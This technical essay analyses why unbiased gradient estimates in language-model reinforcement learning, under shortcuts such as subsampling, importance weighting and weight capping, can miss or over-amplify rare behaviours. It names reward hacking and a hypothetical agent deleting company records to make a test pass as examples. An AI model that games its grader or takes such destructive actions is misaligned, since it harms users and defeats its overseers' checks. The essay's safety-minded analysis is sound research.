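# Why "unbiased in expectation" is a weak guarantee for what training does to rare behaviours

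## What an unbiased estimate promises, and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it produce answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers apply it to models that have already learned to predict text, and it has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. It takes a lot of computation because the model must generate many answers for each small improvement. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, such as reusing old answers, generating fewer of them, or learning from only part of each. They often defend a shortcut by proving that its estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that, averaged over all possible random draws, it gives the same adjustment as the full calculation.

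A training run is only one draw, however. Its result will be close to the average for something a model does in half of its answers, but can be far from the average for something it does once in 100,000. Behaviours that developers badly want to encourage or eliminate can be that rare, at least early in training. One example is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

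### The policy gradient

A *policy* is the model regarded as a rule for choosing: given a prompt, it assigns a probability p(y) to every possible response y. It writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so p(y) is a product of token probabilities, and all of them depend on the model's parameters, θ. A *rollout* is one complete response, or one complete episode where the task involves tools. A grader gives each rollout a *reward* R(y), often simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

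J(θ) = Σ p(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over every response the model could write. Nobody can compute that sum. Sampling can estimate its gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J fastest, and the derivation, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives at length, needs only one identity: ∇p = p ∇log p. With it,

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) · R(y) ∇log p(y).

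The right-hand side is an average under the model's own probabilities. So draw N rollouts from the model and take

ĝ = (1/N) Σ R(yᵢ) ∇log p(yᵢ).

Each term has ∇J as its average, hence so does ĝ. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, and it is unbiased.

Under the formula, each sampled rollout pushes the parameters towards making that rollout more likely, in proportion to its reward. A behaviour that appears in none of the N rollouts adds no term to the sum. Its probability may still change, since all behaviours share the same parameters, but the update contains no direct evidence about whether the behaviour deserved reward.

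Subtracting a constant *baseline* b from the reward does not change the average of the gradient estimate. The probabilities add up to 1, so Σ ∇p(y) = 0 and the extra term b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) vanishes. The difference R − b is called the *advantage*, and it measures how much better a rollout scored than the baseline. A good baseline makes the estimate steadier without biasing it.

Three standard definitions make "steadier" precise. The *bias* of ĝ is the gap between its average and the true gradient g. The *variance* is the average squared distance of ĝ from its own average. The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance of ĝ from g, and it splits exactly:

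mean squared error = bias² + variance.

This estimator has high variance when used to train language models. Lambert points to small sets of rollouts and to sparse rewards, where most scores are 0 or 1. Longer responses also increase the variance. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) works through the usual case, in which one final pass-or-fail score multiplies the gradient of every token. The variance of the sum then contains one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens (499,500 pairs in a 1,000-token response). In the worst case, where the tokens' contributions all rise and fall together, the variance grows with the square of the length.

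### GRPO and its costs

Much current work starts from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model generates a *group* of G rollouts; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the rollout receives that advantage. The group average replaces the separate value model that earlier methods trained to predict rewards.

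Two further parts of GRPO account for the model changing as it learns. The version that generated the rollouts, the *behaviour policy*, may lag behind the version now being updated, so GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the behaviour policy. It then applies clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its ratio rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative. GRPO then averages over the tokens of each rollout and over the group. Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

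Generating rollouts is usually the slowest part of training; Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, cite profiles in which it takes about 70% of the running time. Part of that time is spent waiting, because a synchronous system cannot start the update until the longest response in the batch is finished, as *TAILROLL* (2026) notes. Separating generation from training and reusing earlier rollouts can reduce both generation time and waiting, and *ReFlow* (2026) reports up to 2.06 times the throughput from doing so. The learning step must then store intermediate results for every token of every long response. The gradients and the optimiser's records also take memory. By compressing the gradients, *LoGRA* (2026) trained a model of 27 billion parameters for over 1,100 steps on one eight-GPU machine that could not hold the standard version.

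### The exact claim

Write g(θ) for the gradient that a method aims at and ĝ for its estimate. Unbiasedness is the statement

average of ĝ, given θ, = g(θ).

Unbiasedness concerns a single update from fixed parameters, averaged over every batch the sampling procedure could have produced. The training run uses only one of those batches for that update.

Sang and colleagues train on a random subset of tokens and weight each token by one divided by its chance of being selected. They prove that the average over the random choice of tokens equals the gradient GRPO would have computed from all of them. But GRPO's gradient is itself a biased estimate of ∇J, so theirs has the same bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces this bias to two divisions. Dividing by response length makes the penalty per token smaller in a long wrong answer than in a short one, and dividing by the group's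 standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all advantages are zero and the group produces no update. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, look only at the groups that do produce an update. The error in the advantage averages to zero over all groups, but in these groups the advantage is too low on average for prompts that the model solves less than half the time, and too high for prompts it solves more often. Take a prompt with a success rate of one in 1,000 and groups of eight. In a group with one success, that rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 (before any division by the standard deviation), while its true advantage is 0.999. Most of this shortfall is harmless, since multiplying every advantage by 8/7 would correct it, and that amounts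 to a slightly higher learning rate. The larger problem is that more than 99% of groups contain no success and so produce no update, which an average over all groups does not reveal.

Even when ĝ estimates the right target and is correct on average, unbiasedness does not determine how widely ĝ varies, what update the optimiser computes from it, or where a long series of updates ends.

Results on the estimate's scatter exist, but they are separate from unbiasedness. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that, for a simplified GRPO without the division by standard deviation, the leading part of the mean squared error for a given prompt falls in proportion to 1/G. But this guarantee covers the gradient's total error, summed over all parameters. With equal weights, a behaviour that occurs at rate q contributes to that sum roughly in proportion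 to q, so the total error can be small while the part of the gradient that concerns the rare behaviour is nearly all noise.

The optimiser does not apply ĝ directly. It usually shrinks updates that exceed a size limit and rescales each parameter's step by its recent history. These operations do not preserve averages, so the step can be biased even when ĝ is unbiased. Suppose one component of ĝ is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 the tenth time, so that its average is 1. Capping it at 2 lowers the average to 0.2.

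Over a long series of updates, each update changes the model that generates the next batch, so an early accident alters later batches. To say where the process ends, Zhou and colleagues need assumptions unrelated to bias: rewards within fixed bounds, an expected reward that varies smoothly with the parameters, a condition that rules out flat regions far from the optimum, and a suitable schedule of learning rates. They then bound the gap in expected reward between the trained model and the best possible one. With rewards between 0 and 2, as in their setting, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts can move expected reward by at most 0.00002. A model with the behaviour and one without it would look almost the same by that measure.

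### One rollout in 100,000

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in one out of 100,000 rollouts, and assume for simplicity that this rate stays fixed during training. A training run of a million rollouts will then contain 10 occurrences on average. Counts of rare independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 3.2. Most runs will contain between 7 and 13 occurrences, and about one run in 22,000 will contain none.

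Now cut the cost. Keep each rollout with probability one tenth and give the survivors a weight of 10. On average one occurrence survives, and it counts ten times, so the expected total is 10 as before. The estimate is unbiased. Its distribution has changed a great deal:

| | All 1,000,000 rollouts | One tenth kept, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weighted total | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 10 |
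| Chance of no occurrence | 0.005% | 37% |
| Chance of a total of 20 or more | 0.3% | 26% |

In 37% of runs, the training signal contains no instance of the behaviour, and in another 26% the behaviour counts at least double. If the behaviour is an exploit that the grader would have caught, training never penalises it directly in the first group of runs. If the grader rewards the exploit, training never reinforces it in the first group and reinforces it at twice the proper strength or more in the second. The developer gets only one run, and the proof that the estimate is unbiased does not show which kind it is.

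The effect comes from losing the information in the 900,000 rollouts that the run dropped, not from the weights, which keep the average right. Generating only 100,000 rollouts in the first place and averaging over them would have the same effect.

By comparison, a behaviour that occurs in a tenth of all rollouts occurs 100,000 times in the full run, with a standard deviation of 300, an error of 0.3%. After the same cut, the standard deviation is about 1,000, an error of 1%. The cut multiplies the error by a little over three for both behaviours, but only the common behaviour's error is still small afterwards. A benchmark score is an average over common behaviours, so a shortcut can leave it intact, and the score is then little evidence about the rare ones.

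Suppose the million rollouts are split into 1,000 updates, each using a batch of 1,000, which is close to the batch size in DeepSeekMath. The expected number of occurrences per batch is 0.01, but about 990 batches have none. In the full run, about ten batches have one each. In the run with tenfold weighting, only about one batch has an occurrence, and it counts ten times. In real training the rate would also change, since each reinforced occurrence makes the next one more likely.

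### When an average is enough

Whether this matters depends on how much harm a single instance of the behaviour can do. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made this distinction in a post on *low stakes alignment*, where alignment means getting an AI system to act as its designers intend. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such situations, only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He calls the rest of the problem, which covers high-stakes situations, "handling catastrophes".

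He also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions a system makes, ρ the most that any one of them can change the outcome, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can improve the system. The low-stakes goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to order ρk√T, so that the shortfall per decision is of order ρk/√T and shrinks towards zero as T grows. His argument that training can reach this goal relies on an unbiased estimate of the loss. The proof needs a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so he offers a heuristic argument for them. An unbiased estimate is therefore a suitable requirement in this setting, because errors in either direction average out and a behaviour that one round of training misses will appear in the data for the next.

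With a million decisions and a delay of one, √T is 1,000, so, leaving constants aside, a system could meet the goal and still do as much harm as a thousand worst-case decisions. That is acceptable if the worst decision is a clumsy paragraph, but it is no guarantee at all if the worst decision is an agent deleting a company's records to make a test pass. Christiano makes the general point that the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

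Whether the one-in-100,000 behaviour is low-stakes or high-stakes depends on what it does. A harmless verbal tic that survives training in 37% of runs is a nuisance that retraining can deal with. If a destructive action survives at the same rate, a model that retains it and handles ten million requests a day will take that action about 100 times a day, and each instance matters on its own. Christiano notes that low stakes don't guarantee safety, because a situation can also deteriorate through many small changes that humans fail to understand. For that kind of harm, though, averages are at least the right quantity to watch.

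### The case for unbiasedness

Bias is still undesirable. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) give the classic argument that high variance requires more samples, while bias is "more pernicious" because it can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. With N independent samples, the mean squared error is bias² + variance/N, so only the variance term shrinks as N grows. For example, an unbiased estimator with a variance of 100 has a higher error than one with a variance of 10 and a bias of 1 until N reaches 90, where the errors are equal. Beyond 90 samples, the unbiased estimator has the lower error.

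The argument is stronger for rare behaviours. A rule that always discards the second half of each response removes any direct signal about behaviour that appears only there, in every run and at every budget. Sang and colleagues' random subset gives each token some chance of inclusion, so a given run may miss the behaviour, but a large enough run will not. Capping the ratios between the current model and the behaviour policy also causes a lasting bias. *Off-Policy RL* (2025) derives that the estimate stays wrong even with infinitely many samples per batch.

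Experiments partly support the argument. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that removing both of GRPO's divisions stopped responses from growing after the reward had levelled off and made wrong answers much shorter. So a bias that looks like a bookkeeping detail visibly affected behaviour. But *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain in performance from removing the same two divisions. An unbiased method did beat GRPO in that study, and the paper attributes this to the method's use of fresh rollouts. Older work on simulated robots, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), found that accepting a little bias for less variance sped up early learning, but that low bias mattered for the best final result. Schulman and colleagues themselves proposed an estimator that trades some bias for less variance.

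Bias can even favour rare events. Lambert observes that GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the signal from questions where only a few attempts succeed, and that removing the division loses some of that boost. In a group of 64 attempts with one success, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 7.9 with the division and 0.98 without it. When half the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it. A lone success gets the same boost whether it solves the problem or exploits the grader.

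More samples do reduce variance, but the number needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. To estimate the total for a one-in-100,000 behaviour to within 10% (one standard deviation), a run needs about 100 occurrences, or 10 million rollouts. If it keeps only a tenth of the rollouts it generates, it must generate 100 million, which is the kind of computation the shortcut was meant to avoid.

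## Importance weighting: a correct average carried by a few large weights

Reusing rollouts from an earlier version of the model saves computation, but they no longer follow the current model's probabilities. Importance weighting corrects for this by weighting each rollout according to how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the earlier version was. The correction is exact on average, but it can put most of the total weight on a handful of rollouts. A run that happens not to draw them gets a wrong estimate, often with no visible sign of the error.

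### The weight and its second moment

Write μ(y) for the probability of a response y under the behaviour policy and, as before, p(y) for its probability under the current model. The importance weight is w(y) = p(y)/μ(y). For any quantity f(y), such as one rollout's term in the gradient,

Σ μ(y) w(y) f(y) = Σ p(y) f(y),

because μ cancels. The average of w(y) f(y) over N old rollouts is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average of f under the current model. Setting f to 1 shows that the weights themselves average exactly 1.

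The identity fails if μ(y) is zero for a response that the current model can produce. This can happen in systems that generate text with top-p sampling, which never picks the least likely tokens. If a behaviour depends on one of those tokens, the data contain no example of it, so no weight can restore it.

The scatter of the estimate depends on the *second moment* of the weights, which is the average of their squares:

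M = Σ μ(y) w(y)² = Σ p(y) w(y).

When the two models agree, every weight is 1 and so is M. M − 1 is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two models, and it equals the variance of a single weight. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives the mean squared error of the average of N weights as (M − 1)/N. The *effective sample size* is N/M, so 1,000 rollouts with M = 4 are equivalent to 250 equally weighted ones. Nobody knows M in a real run, so practitioners estimate the effective sample size from the drawn weights as (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ².

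This figure describes the sample as a whole and can be badly wrong for a rare behaviour. Call the behaviour B, with rates p(B) under the current model and μ(B) under the behaviour policy, and suppose that every rollout showing it has the same weight, p(B)/μ(B). The squared relative error of the estimated rate is then

(1/μ(B) − 1)/N.

The current rate p(B) has dropped out, so the precision depends only on how many examples the old model generated. Suppose the old model showed the behaviour once in 100,000 rollouts, the current model shows it once in 10,000, and the run reuses 100,000 old rollouts. These contain one example on average, with a weight of 10, and there is a 37% chance they contain none. The same number of fresh rollouts from the current model would contain about ten. Yet M is only 1.0008, and the effective sample size is 99.9% of N.

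### A loop with infinite variance

The second moment can even be infinite while the average stays correct. The standard example comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, and McGill University's lecture slides, *Off-Policy Learning*, reproduce it. The example has one state and two actions, "end" and "back". Choosing "end" stops the episode with no reward. Choosing "back" returns to the same state with probability 0.9, and otherwise stops the episode with a reward of 1. The target policy always chooses "back", so it eventually collects the reward and its true value is 1. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 0.5.

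Consider an episode that returns to the state k times and then earns the reward. The behaviour policy must have chosen "back" k + 1 times, so this episode has probability

0.5^(k+1) × 0.9^k × 0.1 = 0.05 × 0.45^k.

The target policy makes each of those choices with certainty, which doubles the weight at every step and gives 2^(k+1) in total. Every other episode earns nothing. The expected estimate is therefore

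Σ 0.05 × 0.45^k × 2^(k+1) = 0.1 × Σ 0.9^k = 1,

which is correct. For the second moment, the weight enters squared:

Σ 0.05 × 0.45^k × 4^(k+1) = 0.2 × Σ 1.8^k.

The terms are 0.2, 0.36, 0.648 and so on, each 1.8 times the one before, so the sum is infinite. The terms grow because each further return makes an episode less than half as likely but quadruples its squared weight.

A run of a million episodes has a 56% chance of containing no rewarded episode that returns 15 times or more. Those long episodes account for 0.9^15, or 21%, of the true value, and runs without them average about 0.79. About one run in 95 contains an episode with at least 20 returns, which by itself adds 2.1 or more to the estimate. The law of large numbers guarantees that the running average converges to 1, but it does so very slowly. Even with a hundred million episodes, most runs miss the episodes that account for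 the last 11% of the value. The textbook plots ten runs, and they have not settled at 1 after millions of episodes.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. In the loop, it gives exactly 1 after the first rewarded episode. Its bias fades as data accumulate, and the slides describe its variance as usually far lower. It helps less with a rare behaviour, because dividing by the total weight doesn't add examples that are missing from the data.

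A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so the second moment of its importance weights is finite if the behaviour policy gives every response some probability. But each weight is a product of one factor per token, so the weights can still grow as responses get longer.

### How many samples are enough

An infinite variance does not always make an estimate useless, because the variance can come from events too rare to affect most runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, found a better guide to the number of samples needed. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which is the average of log w over the current model's own responses:

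KL = Σ p(y) log w(y).

They prove that roughly exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient. The estimate is probably close to the truth with many more samples than that, while with many fewer the sampled weights probably add up to much less than they should. "Many" means that the gap between the log of the sample size and KL is large compared with the typical spread of log w. The result is sharp when that spread is small compared with KL.

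Both criteria average the same weights under the current model. M is the ordinary average, and exp(KL) is the geometric average, which is never larger. A few enormous weights raise M far more than exp(KL). If those weights belong to responses that are rare even for the current model, most estimates of a common quantity are nearly right without them.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with coin tosses. Suppose the data come from sets of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the aim is to learn about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give an exp(KL) of about 3,700 samples, whereas the second moment is about 2.8 million. Because the spread of log w is wide, the exp(KL) threshold is uncertain by a factor of about 50 either way. In Sutton and Barto's loop, the second moment is infinite, but KL is 10 log 2 and exp(KL) is only 1,024. The spread there is so wide that exp(KL)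 is a poor guide to the sample size needed, which is why a million episodes still fall short.

The lower threshold is no comfort for rare behaviours. To estimate the rate of a rare event with a small *relative* error, Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant KL compares the behaviour policy with the current model's responses *given that the event occurs*. The required number of samples then splits into two factors,

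(1/μ(B)) × exp(KL between the two models' ways of showing B).

The second factor is at least 1, so if the old model shows the behaviour once in 100,000 rollouts, the estimate needs at least about 100,000 rollouts. It needs more if the current model carries out the behaviour differently.

Variance and KL sometimes agree. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) studies events that become rarer as the random noise in a system shrinks. The usual method shifts the sampling towards the most likely way for the event to happen, then reweights the samples to keep the estimate unbiased. Its relative error still grows in proportion to the noise strength to the power −1/4, so a 10,000-fold reduction in noise raises the error tenfold and the required sample a hundredfold. Both criteria give the same growth rate here. This sampler was designed to target the rare event, whereas the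 behaviour policy in language-model training is just an older model that nobody chose for its ability to produce the rare behaviour.

### Tiny differences over thousands of tokens

A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. Suppose these log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that the two models typically disagree about a token's probability by 2%. For the weights to average 1, the mean log-ratio must be −0.02²/2 = −0.0002.

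Over 10,000 tokens, the means add up to −2 and the variances to 4, so the log-weight of a whole response is normal with mean −2 and standard deviation 2. When the mean is minus half the variance, as it is here, the second moment of the weight is e raised to the variance, which is e⁴, or about 55. At 40,000 tokens, it is e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million.

| Response length | Median weight | Weights below 1 | Second moment | exp(KL) |
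|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.82 | 62% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.14 | 84% | 55 | 7.4 |
| 40,000 tokens | 0.0003 | 98% | 8.9 million | 3,000 |

When rollouts are 10,000 tokens long, the heaviest 2.3% carry half of the total weight. At 40,000 tokens, the heaviest 1 in 32,000 or so carry half. A batch of 1,000 rollouts of that length will usually contain none of these, so almost every rollout in it gets too little weight.

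The weighted count of a rare behaviour usually falls below its expected value, because examples are scarce and most of those that do occur have small weights. If both models show a behaviour once in 100,000 rollouts, in responses of 10,000 tokens, and its examples have the same spread of weights as everything else, its expected weighted count in a pool of 100,000 old rollouts is 1. But about 84% of pools give a count below 1, including the 37% that contain no example, and about one pool in 60 gives a count above 10. With fresh, unweighted rollouts, a count above 10 would occur about once in 100 million pools.

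So most runs would reinforce or penalise the behaviour too weakly, and a few would do it far too strongly. In the earlier example of a million rollouts, the expected count stays at 10, but the standard deviation of the count rises from 3.2 to 23, and to about 9,400 at 40,000 tokens.

### What the measured effective sample size misses

The scatter of the weights during training is an unreliable safeguard because it can be measured only from the weights in the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the measured variance will probably be below that tolerance, whether or not the estimate has converged. Their bound on this sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the proof establishes a principle, not a practical limit. But in the coin example the problem appeared at ordinary sample sizes. The measured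 standard deviation stayed fairly small from the first sample to the millionth and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

They also describe a simple case that fits a rare behaviour well and in which even their preferred check fails. The behaviour policy chooses evenly among 100,000 responses. The current model gives about half of its probability to one response and spreads the rest evenly over the others. That one response might be an exploit the model has since learned to use half the time. Its weight is about 50,000, and every other response has a weight of about 0.5.

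A sample of 10,000 rollouts has a 90% chance of missing the exploit. If the sample misses it, all the weights are equal and the measured effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum. If exactly one rollout shows the exploit, the effective sample size drops to 1.2.

In this extreme case, checking the average weight would have revealed the problem, because the weights average 0.5 when they should average 1. The same check would miss the behaviour that grew from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, because the weights in a sample with no example of it average 0.9999.

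Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. A share below, say, 1% suggests that the sample is big enough. In the coin example, this check correctly showed that small samples had not converged. For cases where the second moment is infinite, Sanz-Alonso proposes an effective sample size based on KL divergence. Both methods can reveal that a few weights dominate a sample, but they can't detect a large weight that the sample does not contain.

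### Where the weights come from

The two models differ partly because the behaviour policy can be one or more updates behind, and partly because of software. Most systems write responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Even with the same parameters, the two engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces this second part to two causes. The engines use different low-level programs for the same mathematics. Computers also round intermediate results, so the total depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of requests in a batch. In one case, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had written "The problem states", and the inference engine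 continued with "that". The training engine, given the same text and parameters, ranked a colon and a line break first.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the numerical gap and the gap due to age separately. They computed a third probability for each token, using the training engine with the old parameters. This differs from the inference engine's probability only for numerical reasons, and from the current model's probability only because the parameters are older. They trained two small Qwen3 models on number puzzles for 40 updates. When the inference engine used a compressed 8-bit number format, the numerical gap stayed at about 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token throughout training. In the common 16-bit format BF16, it was below 0.001. Summed over a response, the gap due to age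 grew by about 0.7 nats per update, which is a factor of two in probability. A generator that is ten updates behind could therefore be off by a factor of about 1,000 for a whole response.

The numerical gap alone can exceed the 2% of the worked example. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured a KL of 0.0008 nats per token with standard vLLM in BF16. If the log-ratios were normally distributed, this would imply a standard deviation of 0.04, twice the value assumed above. The weights for 10,000-token responses would then have the second moment that the table gives for 40,000 tokens.

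Real log-ratios are not normal, however. They are nearly zero for most tokens and large for a few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* recorded the average and the largest gap in every training batch of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The average was small, but the largest gaps came close to 1.0. The paper defines the gap as a difference in log-probability, so a value of 1.0 means that one engine considers the token 2.7 times as likely as the other does. (One sentence in the paper calls it a difference in probability, which would be far more extreme: one engine would be nearly certain of a token that the other all but rules out.)

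Heavy tails also make the effective sample size fall sooner. In the larger of the two models that Li, Zhou and Lan trained, with a generator that kept its initial parameters, the effective sample size of the token weights dropped below half at update 11. Under a normal distribution with the same average, this would have happened at update 14. Training with importance weights, which they capped at 2, also began to depart from training on fresh rollouts at update 11. By update 30 the gap was 152 times the ordinary difference between two runs on fresh rollouts. The measured effective sample size therefore gave a useful warning here, where the drift affected many tokens at once, but it would hardly have changed if the drift had been confined to one rare behaviour.

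Leaving the weights out is also risky. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compared vLLM with a purpose-built inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. Both runs trained a 30-billion-parameter model using plain REINFORCE, without importance weights. With vLLM, the training reward peaked at 0.57 around update 280 and then fell to 0.26. With the matching engine, it reached 0.75. The runs differed only in the inference engine, so the mismatch caused the collapse.

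### One weight per response, per token or per prefix

The exact correction weights every token in a response by the product of all the response's token ratios. GRPO weights each token by only its own ratio. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares these with two other choices. A *cumulative* weight multiplies the ratios from the start of the response up to the current token. GSPO uses a *length-normalised* weight, which is the geometric mean of all the ratios in the response.

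If the token ratios are independent, the variance of a product of t ratios is (1 + χ²)^t − 1, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence at a single token. In the worked example χ² is 0.0004, which gives these figures for a response of 10,000 tokens:

| Weight | Unbiased? | Variance at token 1,000 | Variance at token 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Yes | 54 | 54 |
| Cumulative | Yes, if the advantage depends only on the text so far | 0.49 | 54 |
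| Single token | No | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Length-normalised | No | 0.00000004 | 0.00000004 |

Single-token weights have low variance because they leave out most of the correction. They adjust for how likely the current model is to choose a token given the preceding text, but not for how likely it is to have generated that text. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about weights that correct for the difference between the training and inference engines.

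The omission matters a great deal for a behaviour whose frequency has changed. Suppose an exploit takes ten tokens, and the current model is 1.26 times as likely as the old one to choose each of them. The exploit is then about ten times as common as before, so each of its tokens should have a weight of about 10. Single-token weighting gives each one a weight of only 1.26, about an eighth of the correct value. More data would not reduce this bias, and an average over mostly unchanged behaviours may not reveal it.

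*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between the single-token and whole-response gradients. The bound grows with e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute log-ratios over the response. In the worked example, D is about 160 for 10,000 tokens, which makes the bound far too large to be informative. e^D − 1 stays below about 10% only for the first six tokens. The true gap may be much smaller because positive and negative log-ratios partly cancel, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

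Zhang and colleagues prove that cumulative weights are unbiased and vary less than whole-response weights, because the ratios of later tokens average 1 and add only noise. At token 1,000 of the example, the variance is about 109 times smaller. But the two weights are identical by the last token, so cumulative weights barely reduce the variance for a behaviour that appears late in a long response.

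The proof also requires an advantage that depends only on the text up to the current token, but Zhang and colleagues give every token the score of the finished response, as GRPO does. That score also depends on the later tokens. The old model wrote those tokens, and the cumulative weight does not correct for this. Suppose an opening leads the current model to an exploit half the time, but led the old model to it once in 1,000 attempts. With cumulative weights, the opening would get credit as if the exploit still followed it once in 1,000 attempts. Only the whole-response weight is unbiased with such a score, and it has the highest variance in the table.

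Lower variance in each weight does not guarantee lower variance in the complete estimate. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) built small two-step problems in which they could calculate the variances exactly. They compared two ways of estimating a policy's total reward: cumulative weights, which weight each reward by the ratios up to that step, and whole-episode weights. In one problem, the cumulative method had a variance of 0.245, against 0.12 for whole-episode weights. In another it did better, with 0.453 against 0.542. Either method can have the lower variance because the estimate adds up the terms from all the steps, and changing the weights also changes how far errors at different steps cancel. Liu and colleagues also find conditions under which cumulative weights are much better over long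 episodes, so the two-step problems are not evidence that cumulative weights usually do worse.

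## Capping the weights: where the bias lands

A simple remedy for very large weights is to cap them. The cap makes the estimate vary less but biases it. The bias comes from actions that the behaviour policy rarely took and the current model takes more often, such as those in a rare behaviour that training has begun to reinforce.

### How much of the gradient survives

Write w = p/μ for the importance weight of a single token, where p and μ are now that token's probabilities under the current model and the behaviour policy. A *weight cap* replaces w with min(w, C) for some constant C, so the token contributes

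min(w, C) · A ∇log p

to the gradient, where A is the advantage. The literature calls this truncated importance sampling, although it does not shorten any response.

To see where the error lands, take any quantity f and average it over the old model's choices, using the capped weights:

Σ μ · min(p/μ, C) · f = Σ min(p, Cμ) · f.

Without the cap, the sum would be Σ p f, so the cap reduces an action's probability by p − Cμ if p is larger than Cμ, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A cap of 2 never affects an action that the old model chose at least half the time, because p cannot exceed 1. In return, the second moment of the capped weights cannot exceed C, however far the two models have drifted apart.

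Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 0.0001 and the current model gives it 0.001. Its correct weight is 10, so a cap of 2 reduces its gradient to a fifth of what it should be. A token whose probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6 has a weight of 1.2, so the cap doesn't affect it.

GRPO takes a different limit from *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, an algorithm from 2017. (Gradient clipping, which shrinks a whole update, is a separate operation.) For each token, PPO maximises

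min(w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function moves w to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside. A typical ε is 0.2. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, write out the resulting gradient. It is w A ∇log p up to the limit (a ratio of 1.2 for a positive advantage, 0.8 for a negative one) and zero beyond it, so the PPO clip removes either all of a token's gradient or none of it.

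With ε at 0.2, a rewarded token that starts at a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before clipping zeroes its gradient. One that starts at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, a gain 50 times as large. The rarer token can still pass 0.012, because a single update can overshoot the limit and updates from other tokens can raise its probability further. Each new batch of rollouts also resets the limit, but a token that stopped at the limit each time would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5, and it would have to appear in all of them.

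How much the clip limits a rare behaviour also depends on whether the behaviour is rare because of one unlikely token or a long run of fairly likely ones. Suppose a behaviour starts with one token at a probability of 0.001 and then continues almost automatically. Its rate can rise only to 0.0012 before the clip removes the opening token's gradient. A behaviour that needs ten tokens in a row, each with a probability of 0.5, is about equally rare, but each token can rise to 0.6, so the behaviour's rate can rise by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about six.

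The Chinese company MiniMax introduced a third method, CISPO, in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). For each token it maximises

ŵ A log p, with ŵ = clip(w, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high),

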